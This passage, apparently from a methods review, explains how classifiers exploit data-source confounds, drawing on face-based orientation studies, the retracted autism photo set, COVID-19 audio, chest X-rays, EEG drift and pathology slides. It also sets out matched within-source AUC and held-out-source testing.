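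*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) summarises the opposing argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women more often wore makeup, while gay men and women more often wore glasses. Straight men were more likely to have substantial facial hair and to work outdoors, which could darken their skin. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the classifier's 0.71 from one photograph.

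They attributed the face-shape results to camera angle. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If gay and straight people tend to hold the camera at different heights, their faces will appear to differ in shape even if the real shapes are the same.

Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming and expression play a part. In notes on the study last updated in 2022, they report that lesbians tended to wear less eye makeup and smile less than straight women, and that straight men and lesbians wore baseball caps more often. They say the study was about privacy, not the origins of sexual orientation, and that the results' agreement with the hormone theory does not prove the theory.

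They offer two replies to the objection that people on dating sites may signal their orientation. The classifier did about as well on photographs from Facebook, and humans judged the dating photographs no better than they had judged standardised photographs in earlier studies. The Facebook result is the stronger reply, because human performance is a poor guide to what a network can find in a picture, as Liu and He's comparison showed.

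### What remained in the replication

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from dating sites in several countries, removing or balancing different cues. The table gives AUCs for one photograph per person.

| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a face-recognition network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| The face blurred to 5 by 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
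| Network features, with facial hair equally common in both groups | 0.67 | not tested |
| Network features, with glasses equally common in both groups | 0.67 | not tested |

Balancing facial hair or glasses hardly changed the result, so neither cue alone can explain it for men. An image of 25 coloured squares was about as useful as the landmarks. Such an image shows almost nothing about the shape of the jaw or nose, but it keeps the rough pattern of light and colour, which could come from skin, makeup, lighting, the phone or the way a website processes its pictures. Leuner mentions most of these and does not claim to know which matter.

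The test of head angle does not fully support Leuner's conclusion that pose and sexual orientation were unrelated. Leuner excluded faces that pointed far up, down or sideways, and among the rest, no single angle had a correlation above 0.16 with sexual orientation. But most of the correlations were statistically significant, and Leuner did not test how well the three angles together could predict sexual orientation. Leuner also notes that the gay men's slightly narrower jaws and the gay women's slightly wider ones could reflect either biology or differences in camera angle.

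In another test, Leuner used six portraits of three people who had changed their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. Each model gave the same answer for both portraits of each person. Three people are too few to show much, and a model that called everyone straight would have produced the same consistency.

Leuner's data also had a source problem. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added pictures from a site for gay men and another for gay women. In the initial download, those sites supplied about 90% of the gay men's photographs and 93% of the gay women's. If the final random selection kept these proportions, a classifier that recognised only the website would have an AUC of about 0.95 for men and 0.96 for women.

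The actual AUCs were far lower, so the classifiers did not recognise the website perfectly. But even weak recognition could have produced an AUC of 0.68. Leuner could have checked this by running the experiment only on the general site, which alone had 11,030 photographs of gay men and 5,951 of gay women before filtering.

Kosinski and Wang cite Leuner's work as a successful replication. It confirms that a classifier can beat chance on dating photographs, but it gives little support to their account of facial shape. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in their study but among the least in Leuner's, where the eyes were the most informative.

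### Political orientation on one website

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used a better arrangement of sources. Its profile pictures of 1,085,795 people came from a dating website and Facebook, and every sample contained both liberals and conservatives, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising which website or country a picture came from. The table gives the AUCs.

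| Tested on | All pairs | Pairs of the same age, sex and ethnicity | All pairs, trained on another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dating site | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 (US Facebook) |
| Canadian dating site | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 (US dating site) |
| UK dating site | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 (US dating site) |
| US Facebook | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (US dating site) |

Age, sex and ethnicity account for part of the accuracy, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. Most of the accuracy remained when Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three. The classifiers also worked across websites and countries, so their accuracy did not come mainly from a quirk of one dataset.

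Kosinski then tested how well individual cues predicted political orientation in the Facebook sample. Head angle gave an AUC of 0.58 and emotional expression 0.57, while facial hair and glasses gave 0.51 to 0.52. All of them together gave 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the full classifier. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look surprised more often.

The gap between 0.59 and 0.73 does not prove that the classifier used permanent facial features. Another program estimated the expressions and angles, with some error, and the measured cues did not include makeup, lighting, image quality and much else. Kosinski says better measurements of more such cues might fully explain the result. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023) argues that researchers still needed to confirm that faces mattered at all, because nobody had mapped which parts of the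 photographs informed these predictions.

### Expressionless faces in a laboratory

In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in the same way in a laboratory. They controlled expression, head angle, self-presentation and the properties of the images. According to ID Tech Wire's *Facial Recognition Can Predict Political Beliefs, Study Suggests* (2024), the controls covered makeup and jewellery.

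After the researchers also accounted for age, sex and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's political orientation, compared with 0.21 for human raters. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds very roughly to an AUC of 0.6, which is much less accurate than the predictions from profile pictures. The two studies used different people and different amounts of training data, so the drop does not measure exactly how much self-presentation contributed.

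A model based on the laboratory photographs also predicted the political orientation of 3,401 politicians from ordinary pictures, with a correlation of about 0.13. The effect is small, but it is difficult to attribute to the data source, because everyone in the laboratory had the same camera and instructions.

Even so, ruling out the source does not show that the classifier detects a fixed biological trait. The controls removed temporary differences such as a smile, but how people live also has lasting effects on their faces. The effects of weight, sun exposure, dental work and years of habitual expressions could remain in a neutral portrait. For example, the conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which could reflect differences in body weight as well as bone.

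Kosinski and Wang describe three ways a trait and a face can become linked. A person's character can influence their appearance over time, their appearance can shape their character by influencing how others treat them, or a third factor such as hormones, genes or the environment can affect both. A correlation in standardised photographs is compatible with all three.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. If the claim is that profile pictures can expose someone's politics or sexual orientation, makeup, glasses and camera angle are legitimate evidence, because they will also appear in pictures that a government or employer might collect. Kosinski makes this point about privacy. If the claim is that gay and straight people have different facial bones, the same cues are shortcuts. Traces of a particular dating site's image compression are a shortcut under either claim, because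 photographs from elsewhere would not contain them.

### The autism photographs

The largest group of retractions in this area concerns autism. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, posted more than 2,900 photographs of children on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Half were labeled "autistic" and half "not autistic". The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* identified at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection. In one, Hosseini and colleagues suggested that classifying such photographs could allow earlier and cheaper diagnosis.

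Tim Kersjes leads research-integrity investigations at the publisher Springer Nature. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, he says his team believes Piosenka took the first group of pictures from websites related to autism and the comparison group from across the internet. If so, the type of website coincided with the label, as it did in the criminality studies. Pictures from a charity's website and a general image search could easily differ in pose, lighting and file processing.

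The labels were also unreliable. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody could confirm which children were autistic without identifying them. If some labels are wrong, a perfect autism detector would score below 100%, but a classifier that recognised the type of website could still match every label.

Bishop also said that the varied angles, lighting and expressions would make any real facial differences harder to detect. That is true when the variation is similar in both groups. But if the groups differ in lighting or expression, those differences make the labels easier to predict, so accuracy could rise even as the real facial differences become harder to detect.

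Springer Nature based its retractions on its conclusions that the data were unreliable and that Piosenka had collected the images without ethical approval or consent, not on this source problem. It retracted five publications after 16 November 2025 and planned to retract 33 more. It also decided to remove the text of all but one of the 38, leaving only the retraction notice and details such as the title and authors.

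By March 2026 nearly all of those retractions were complete, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The engineering society IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS had retracted others. Wiley had retracted two of its three papers, but told The Transmitter it did so in 2023 as part of an unrelated investigation. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning.

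Removing the data has been difficult too. Kaggle took down the original collection by May 2022, but Piosenka put it on Google Drive and other users posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images before Kaggle removed it. In April 2026 the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* published an expression of concern about a paper that used this copy. The notice cites reports that the collection includes people without an autism diagnosis, and says there is no information about consent.

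## Comparing cases within the same source

Kosinski tested how much of a classifier's accuracy came from age, sex and ethnicity by comparing only people who matched on all three. Researchers can match on source in the same way. If an ill patient and a healthy one were scanned at the same hospital, recognising the hospital cannot help a classifier rank one above the other. A matched subset is a set of test cases in which positives and negatives share a source or other background variables. The within-source AUC is the AUC computed only over positive-negative pairs from the same source.

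### How to run the test

1. Count the positives and negatives from each source, and keep the sources that have both.
2. Pair every positive with every negative from the same source. To match on age as well, pair only people in the same age group.
3. Score the cases with the original model, unchanged.
4. For each source, find the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher, counting ties as half. Average these shares, weighting each source by its number of pairs.
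5. Report the result beside the pooled AUC (the ordinary AUC over all pairs), with an interval, the number of pairs and the number of people.

The confidence interval should reflect the number of people, because pairs that share a person are not independent. The two hospitals in the earlier example supply 1,800 within-hospital pairs, but every pair includes one of the same 20 people: the 10 healthy patients at A or the 10 ill ones at B. Suppose a classifier's scores are random within each hospital. If the pairs were independent, its within-source AUC would fall between 0.48 and 0.52 in 95% of samples. Because the pairs share people, the range is actually about 0.37 to 0.63. A test set of a random fifth of the patients would have only about 72 pairs, and the range would be 0.19 to 0.81. A common way to calculate the interval is to resample the patients many times and repeat the analysis on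 each sample.

Another option is to draw equal numbers of positives and negatives from each source and calculate an ordinary AUC. Here that means 10 ill and 10 healthy patients from each hospital. A classifier that recognises only the hospital will score 0.5 on these 40 people, as it does on the within-hospital pairs.

The two methods can disagree about a model that uses both illness and hospital. Suppose a model scores every ill patient above every healthy one within each hospital, but also scores everyone from A above everyone from B. Its within-source AUC is 1, but its AUC on the 40 matched patients is 0.75 because it gets half of the between-hospital pairs wrong.

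### Splitting a pooled AUC

Let Pₛ and Nₛ be the numbers of positives and negatives from source s, and let P and N be the totals. There are P × N pairs altogether, and source s supplies Pₛ × Nₛ pairs in which both people come from it. The share of pairs that lie within a source is therefore

w = Σₛ (Pₛ × Nₛ) / (P × N)

The pooled AUC is the average credit over all pairs, so it is a weighted average of the two kinds:

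pooled AUC = w × within-source AUC + (1 − w) × between-source AUC

For the two hospitals, w = (90 × 10 + 10 × 90) / (100 × 100) = 0.18. The table compares a classifier that recognises only the hospital with one that detects the illness imperfectly and ignores the hospital.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Hospital recogniser | Illness detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 18% | 0.5 | 0.90 |
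| Different hospitals | 82% | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| All | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The hospital recogniser's pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, so the pooled AUC doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, while the within-source AUC does.

A small w means that the pooled AUC depends little on how well the model ranks patients within a hospital. It does not by itself indicate confounding. With 100 hospitals of equal size, each half ill and half healthy, w is only 1%, even though the hospital doesn't predict illness.

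A model can have a high within-source AUC and still use the source. If it raises every score from hospital A by the same amount, the increase cancels out in every within-hospital comparison. The increase will still cause false alarms at A if doctors use one threshold for all hospitals. A between-source AUC well above the within-source AUC is a sign that the model may have this problem.

Shortcuts can also vary within a source. For example, a classifier could rank patients from one hospital by detecting the portable X-ray machines that staff use for the sickest. Comparing only patients X-rayed on the same machine would remove that cue.

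### COVID-19 from recorded speech

By July 2022, 93 published papers had presented evidence that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech. In 75 of them the AUC or F1 was above 0.75, and in 44 it was above 0.90. Researchers working on the UK government's pandemic response then collected enough recordings to match people on many variables at once.

Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 adults recorded themselves reading a sentence about afternoon tea, breathing out sharply and coughing. PCR tests showed that 23,514 of them had COVID-19. Some volunteers came through REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of people from England's register of patients, and the others came through the national Test and Trace service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. A larger share of the REACT volunteers were uninfected than of the Test and Trace volunteers.

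The way volunteers were recruited made symptoms an unusually strong indicator of infection. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 among the volunteers, while the researchers estimated it at 0.15 in a general population with 2% of people infected.

For the matched test, they grouped people by recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes-or-no health questions, such as whether the person had a cough or a sore throat. They then drew equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, which gave 907 of each in total. The table shows the results for their best classifier, a neural network that used the spoken sentence.

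| Training data | Test data | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random split | 0.846 | 0.838–0.854 |
| Unmatched | Matched | 0.619 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Unmatched | Matched, later volunteers | 0.621 | 0.605–0.637 |
| Matched | Matched | 0.635 | 0.610–0.660 |
| Matched | Matched, later volunteers | 0.604 | 0.588–0.620 |

The first two rows come from networks trained on different data, so the drop from 0.846 to 0.619 does not measure the effect of matching alone. But scores were also inflated on other unmatched test sets, so the different training data probably explains little of the drop.

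The last two rows address another possibility, that the original network failed to learn the sound of the infection because symptoms were easier to learn. Training on matched people removed that shortcut and hardly changed the result, although the matched training set was fairly small, at 5,198 people.

The low average does not seem to hide groups in which the network worked well. The researchers calculated a separate AUC for each of the 88 largest groups, and 84 of the intervals included 0.62.

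Even 0.62 may overstate how well the network detects the infection itself, since the groups could still differ in symptoms nobody asked about or in the rooms where people recorded themselves. In one exploratory test, the researchers replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person, and a simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. The remaining performance above 0.5 could not have come from sounds unique to COVID-19, but the researchers consider these tests inconclusive.

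### The case against matching on symptoms

Infection causes coughs, so a classifier that detects a COVID-19 cough is responding to a real effect of the disease. Matching on symptoms removes this signal along with the recruitment bias, a mistake epidemiologists call over-matching. If coughing were the only way COVID-19 changed people's recordings, a perfect cough detector would be of some use for finding infections, but its AUC among people matched on coughing would be 0.5.

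The matched AUC of 0.619 therefore measures how much a recording reveals about COVID-19 status among people who have already reported the same symptoms, not how well audio detects COVID-19 overall. The UK researchers chose this question because asking people about their symptoms is simpler than recording audio. They accept that audio could be useful for passive monitoring, or when people have a reason to give false answers.

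Another test of audio did not match participants on symptoms. Its test set was selected to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. Age and gender were balanced between the two groups.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and demographic details | 0.757 |
| All of these | 0.787 |

Of the study's estimates, the AUC of 0.733 is the best one for judging the claim that audio alone can detect COVID-19. It is well above the 0.619 obtained after matching on symptoms, so the objection is right that matching removed useful signal. But much of the 0.733 could come from audible signs that somebody is unwell. A rule that flags everyone with symptoms would catch 65% of infected people and clear 80% of uninfected ones, which gives an AUC of (0.65 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.725.

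Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by a small but statistically clear 0.03. On another group's data, again selected to resemble the general population, the questionnaire outperformed audio by a wider margin, 0.79 to 0.68.

### Choosing what to match on

Whether to match on a variable that correlates with the label depends on what causes the correlation and on what the classifier is supposed to do.

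| Why the variable predicts the label | Example | Whether to match on it |
|---|---|---|
| It affects who enters the data | recruitment route, hospital | yes |
| It affects both the disease and the input | age | yes, to test whether the model detects signs of the disease itself |
| The disease causes it | a cough | only to measure what the model adds to knowing about it |
| Doctors' response to a diagnosis causes it | a chest drain | yes, if the model is meant for undiagnosed patients |

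Whether to match cases on age depends on the purpose of the test. Older people are at greater risk of pneumonia almost everywhere, so a model that estimates age from an X-ray may remain useful at a new hospital. Matching on age removes that benefit from the measured accuracy, which is appropriate if the claim is that the model detects pneumonia itself.

In the UK study, infection causes symptoms, and symptoms also affect who takes part. Matching on symptoms cannot remove their link to participation while keeping their link to infection. Selecting a test set with realistic rates of symptoms, as the UK researchers did, is a better way than matching to estimate performance in the population.

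Matching on each added variable also leaves fewer usable cases, because a group in which everyone has the same label has no pairs to compare. Variables with no link to the label, directly or through recruitment, are therefore not worth matching on.

### Skewing the training data on purpose

Researchers can also create a confound themselves and then test on data without it. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained one network on patients selected so that everyone with a disease was of one sex and everyone without it was of the other. They trained a second network on a similar-sized set in which sex and disease were unrelated. They then tested both networks on the same data, in which sex and disease were also unrelated, so recognising a patient's sex could not help predict disease.

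| Collection and disease | Test patients | AUC, sex and disease unrelated in training | AUC, sex and disease fully linked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital, heart failure | 111 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Networks could recognise sex from these X-rays with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, so a network that recognised only sex would have had a nearly perfect score for disease on a random split of the skewed data.

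Jabbour and colleagues also found that the skewed heart-failure network's scores tracked patients' sex much more closely than heart failure, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.59 respectively. The 0.59 should match the 0.66 in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference, but both are far below 0.92.

Selecting patients by sex also changes which patients a network learns from. To avoid this, a further experiment kept the same training patients and blurred their X-rays very slightly, by one amount for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. The AUC on a balanced test was 0.53 with the pair of blurs that was easiest to tell apart, compared with 0.82 when blur and diagnosis were unrelated in training.

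Some links lowered the AUC, but tying heart failure to pacemakers did not. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, though, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

The balanced test is also useful for judging a remedy. Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network on other chest X-rays and on a pneumonia task without the skew, then trained only its final layer on the skewed heart-failure data. For the data skewed by sex, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.59 to 0.73. However, the scores still ranked patients by sex with an AUC of 0.84, so the network continued to respond to sex.

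### Pictures shown in blocks of time

A source can also be a stretch of time. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object while recording their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). A classifier identified the kind of object from less than half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

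But each person saw all 50 pictures of one kind in a single 25-second block. EEG signals drift slowly, so two recordings from the same block resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. Every block had only one label, and each block was split between the training and test data.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, recorded one person watching the same pictures twice, once in blocks and once in mixed order. They also relabelled the mixed recordings by block number, which was unrelated to the objects in the pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the best of five classifiers.

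| Order of pictures | Label to predict | Slow drift left in | Slow drift filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | kind of object | 100% | 60.5% |
| Mixed | kind of object | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Mixed | number of the block | 100% | 47.7% |

The bottom row shows that the time of recording is enough for a perfect score. Filtering helps but leaves plenty of information about time.

*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, the published version by Li, Johansen and colleagues, reports the same broad pattern in six people. For one of them, the researchers repeated the block recording with the kinds of object in a different order. Classifiers trained on one recording and tested on the other did no better than chance. A classifier that had learned the brain's response to an object should have recognised it at a different point in the session.

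The original group, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, disagreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the original figure, but their best model was still 48.8% accurate after filtering, and they argued that time contributed very little to that accuracy.

Part of their evidence came from the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. A classifier that relied only on time should label a blank segment as the kind of object shown just before or just after it. Depending on the model and filter, the classifiers did this for 3.8% to 9.1% of segments, compared with 5% for guessing. The result counts against a large effect of time, but only if drift affects the classifier the same way when no pictures are shown.

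Palazzo and colleagues also made their own mixed-order recordings and labelled them by block. The 1,000 pictures were split into 20 blocks of 50, so chance accuracy was 5%. With everyone's data combined, accuracy in their main comparison was 5.1% to 11.4%, far below the figures Li and colleagues had found. Palazzo and colleagues attributed the difference to the length of Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about 4 minutes in the original experiment. Tired viewers might stop attending to the pictures, leaving little in the signal except drift. Another difference was that Li and colleagues had analysed each person separately. When Palazzo and colleagues did the same, one network named the block correctly 19.6% of the time, so the effect of time was not negligible in their data either.

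The reply gives good reasons to think that drift was weaker in the original recordings than in Li and colleagues' data, but it does not show that the classifier recognised the objects. When Palazzo and colleagues tried to predict the kind of object from their own mixed-order recordings, accuracy was at chance (2.1% to 3.0%). They argue that mixing the pictures suppresses the brain's response to them. That may be true, but the 48.8% accuracy still comes only from data in which the kind of object coincides with the time of recording.

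In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this design on recordings that contained no brain activity. They attached EEG electrodes to ten watermelons, recorded each for more than an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had viewed 40 kinds of picture in blocks. A simple network predicted the labels with 88.8% accuracy. It was also 69.8% accurate on recordings of people listening to speech, labelled in the same way. These results don't show how much of the 48.8% came from drift, but they do show that high accuracy in this design is not evidence that a classifier detects a response to pictures.

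Mixing the order does not remove every confound. Some experiments show a person the same picture several times, so a classifier can learn the response to that picture in training and then be tested on the same picture. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, identified 16 publications with this problem and estimated that they had overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%. Keeping all responses to a picture in either the training set or the test set avoids the problem.

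### When no source contains both labels

In fully confounded data, w is zero and the within-source AUC is undefined. A researcher should report that no source contains both a positive and a negative case to compare. Defining the source more broadly, such as by hospital instead of department in the retinal autism study, will produce some within-source pairs, but comparing them may not remove any confounding. In the EEG experiment, every participant saw all 40 kinds of object, but matching by participant would leave the time of recording just as informative about which kind was shown.

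The best solution is to collect a few cases that break the link between the source and the target property. If one hospital supplied only ill patients, researchers can test the model on 20 new healthy patients from that hospital and 20 ill ones it has not seen, which gives 400 pairs of ill and healthy patients. A classifier that cannot tell the two groups apart will have an AUC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of such samples. Forty people are enough to cast serious doubt on a claimed AUC of 0.95, though not to distinguish 0.75 from 0.85. For research on criminality, Bowyer and colleagues suggested group photographs, which break the link in the same way. In a recording experiment, a new session with the conditions in mixed order does the same.

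If new data are impossible to get, the pattern of errors may help. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which people imagined or attempted to write letters, with all the trials for one letter in the same part of the session. The classifier's mistakes were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just between letters written with similar movements. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, f and g were also neighbours in time. This points towards recording time as the cue, because a classifier that relied on movement would mainly confuse letters written with similar movements. Error patterns would not have helped with the mutant mice, because related mutations also came from the same study, so both explanations predict the same mistakes.

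Without new data or an informative pattern of errors, the accuracy supports only the claim that the classifier can separate these particular collections or blocks.

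## Testing on sources kept out of training

Matched comparisons stop a model from gaining anything by recognising a source, but they can use the same sources as its training data. The model may also have learned patterns that hold only in those sources. Researchers can check for this by testing it on sources it has never seen. For example, a metal token that identifies one hospital does not help the model at a hospital that uses different tokens.

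### Three designs

The three designs below run from least to most strict.

| Design | What stays out of training | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped split | every example of the patients, objects or authors in the test set | cues that mark a hospital or website, since it supplies both training and test data |
| Leave-one-source-out | every example from the source in the test set | cues that this source shares with the others |
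| External collection | a whole test set that other people gathered independently | cues common to both collections |

A grouped split keeps all scans of one patient, or all texts by one author, together in either the training set or the test set. This stops a model from recognising individual patients in the test set, but it can still recognise their hospital.

Leave-one-source-out means training on all sources but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. With K sources,

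leave-one-source-out score = (1/K) × Σₛ M(f₋ₛ, Dₛ)

Here Dₛ is the data from source s, f₋ₛ is a model trained on everything except Dₛ, and M is a measure such as AUC. The result for each source matters as much as the average, because an average of 0.80 could include a score of 0.55 at one hospital. The design also suits collections assembled from existing datasets, such as those for detecting malicious prompts, with each dataset treated as a source.

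The AUC should be calculated separately for each source and then averaged, because pooling scores from different models can give a misleading result. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's were ill. Suppose a model learns only how common the illness is in its training data. After training on B, it gives everyone from A a score of 0.1, and after training on A, it gives everyone from B a score of 0.9. The AUC is 0.5 within each hospital, but 0.10 for the pooled scores.

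In fully confounded data, each hospital has only ill or only healthy patients, so the researcher has to keep one hospital of each kind out of training to test on both labels. Five hospitals of each kind give 25 such pairs. A high score on these pairs would not rule out that the model relies on a cue that all the ill-only hospitals share.

Before an external test, the researcher should fix the model and its threshold and check that the new collection does not overlap with the training data. The collection should include examples of both classes, ideally from the same sources. Bowyer and colleagues, for instance, tested their mugshot classifier on portraits that all belonged to the negative class, so they could measure only false alarms.

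### New photographs of old objects

Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, reviewed 30 studies of classifiers that identify waste from photographs. Datasets for this task usually contain several pictures of each item. Twenty studies split the pictures without keeping all those of the same item together, nine did not describe the split, and one had an extra test set from another day. No study made sure that its test objects were absent from the training pictures.

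To measure the effect, Jahan and colleagues photographed 172 objects in 23 classes, such as banana peel, plastic bottles and syringes, and recorded which object each of the 4,160 pictures showed. A random split put pictures of 155 objects in both the training and test sets. The table compares F1 scores on this split with scores on objects kept out of training. The pretrained models had already learned from a large collection of general photographs.

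| Model | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained from scratch | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| Small custom network, trained from scratch | 96.9% | 81.4% |

The two versions of MobileNetV3-L perform almost equally well on the random split but are 18 points apart on unseen objects, so the random split hid most of the benefit of pretraining. The figures for unseen objects are less precise than one might expect from 4,160 pictures. Jahan and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling objects instead of pictures, and the interval for the best model runs from 94.5% to 99.4%.

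After a split by object, the training and test objects still share whatever is common to the whole collection. In this case, all the objects came from two districts of northern Bangladesh, and team members photographed nearly all of them indoors. On Dhaka pictures of the 11 classes found in both collections, the pretrained models were 15 to 22 percentage points less accurate than on unseen objects from the original collection. ConvNeXt-T classified 80.1% of the Dhaka pictures correctly, and no model recognised any of the mango peel.

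### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The metal token example comes from a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

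| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two hospitals were tested separately, its AUCs were 0.733 and 0.805, so it ranked Indiana's images at least as well as those from either hospital alone.

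The external test showed that the internal AUC of 0.931 was inflated. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, and about three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs in the combined test compare images from different hospitals. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital changed from set to set.

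| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the imbalance grew in either direction, while the score in Indiana did not. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from as a cue. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest AUCs there, 0.552–0.730 and 0.645–0.819, overlap.

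The study also shows that a single hospital can contain several data sources. A separate network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and its files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A network could therefore use the department as a shortcut even if all its data came from Mount Sinai, and splitting the data by patient would not reveal this.

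### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

Many studies of cancer slides train and test on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed tissue. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could identify the contributing hospital with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. Standard corrections for staining differences lowered these AUCs, but they stayed above 0.85.

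Howard and colleagues then tested how much this mattered for 58 predictions, such as a tumour's mutations or a patient's survival. They compared two forms of three-fold cross-validation. The ordinary form could put slides from the same hospital in different folds. The other kept all of a hospital's slides in one fold, so no network was tested on a hospital it had trained on. This second form is like leave-one-source-out, but holds out a third of the data at a time. An optimisation program grouped the hospitals so that each fold had similar proportions of each label. For 32 of the 58 predictions, it matched the balance of the ordinary folds exactly.

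Keeping hospitals separate lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict in the ordinary test. The table gives some of the AUCs.

| Prediction | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
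| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Networks could still predict most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, and they predicted the grade of head and neck tumours as well as before. They could no longer predict ancestry from breast cancer slides, probably because they had been inferring it from the hospital, and hospitals serve different populations. At the University of Chicago, the only contributor of breast cancer slides with mostly African-ancestry patients, networks from the ordinary test more often mistook European-ancestry patients for African-ancestry ones. This comparison is suggestive, but it included only three patients of European ancestry.

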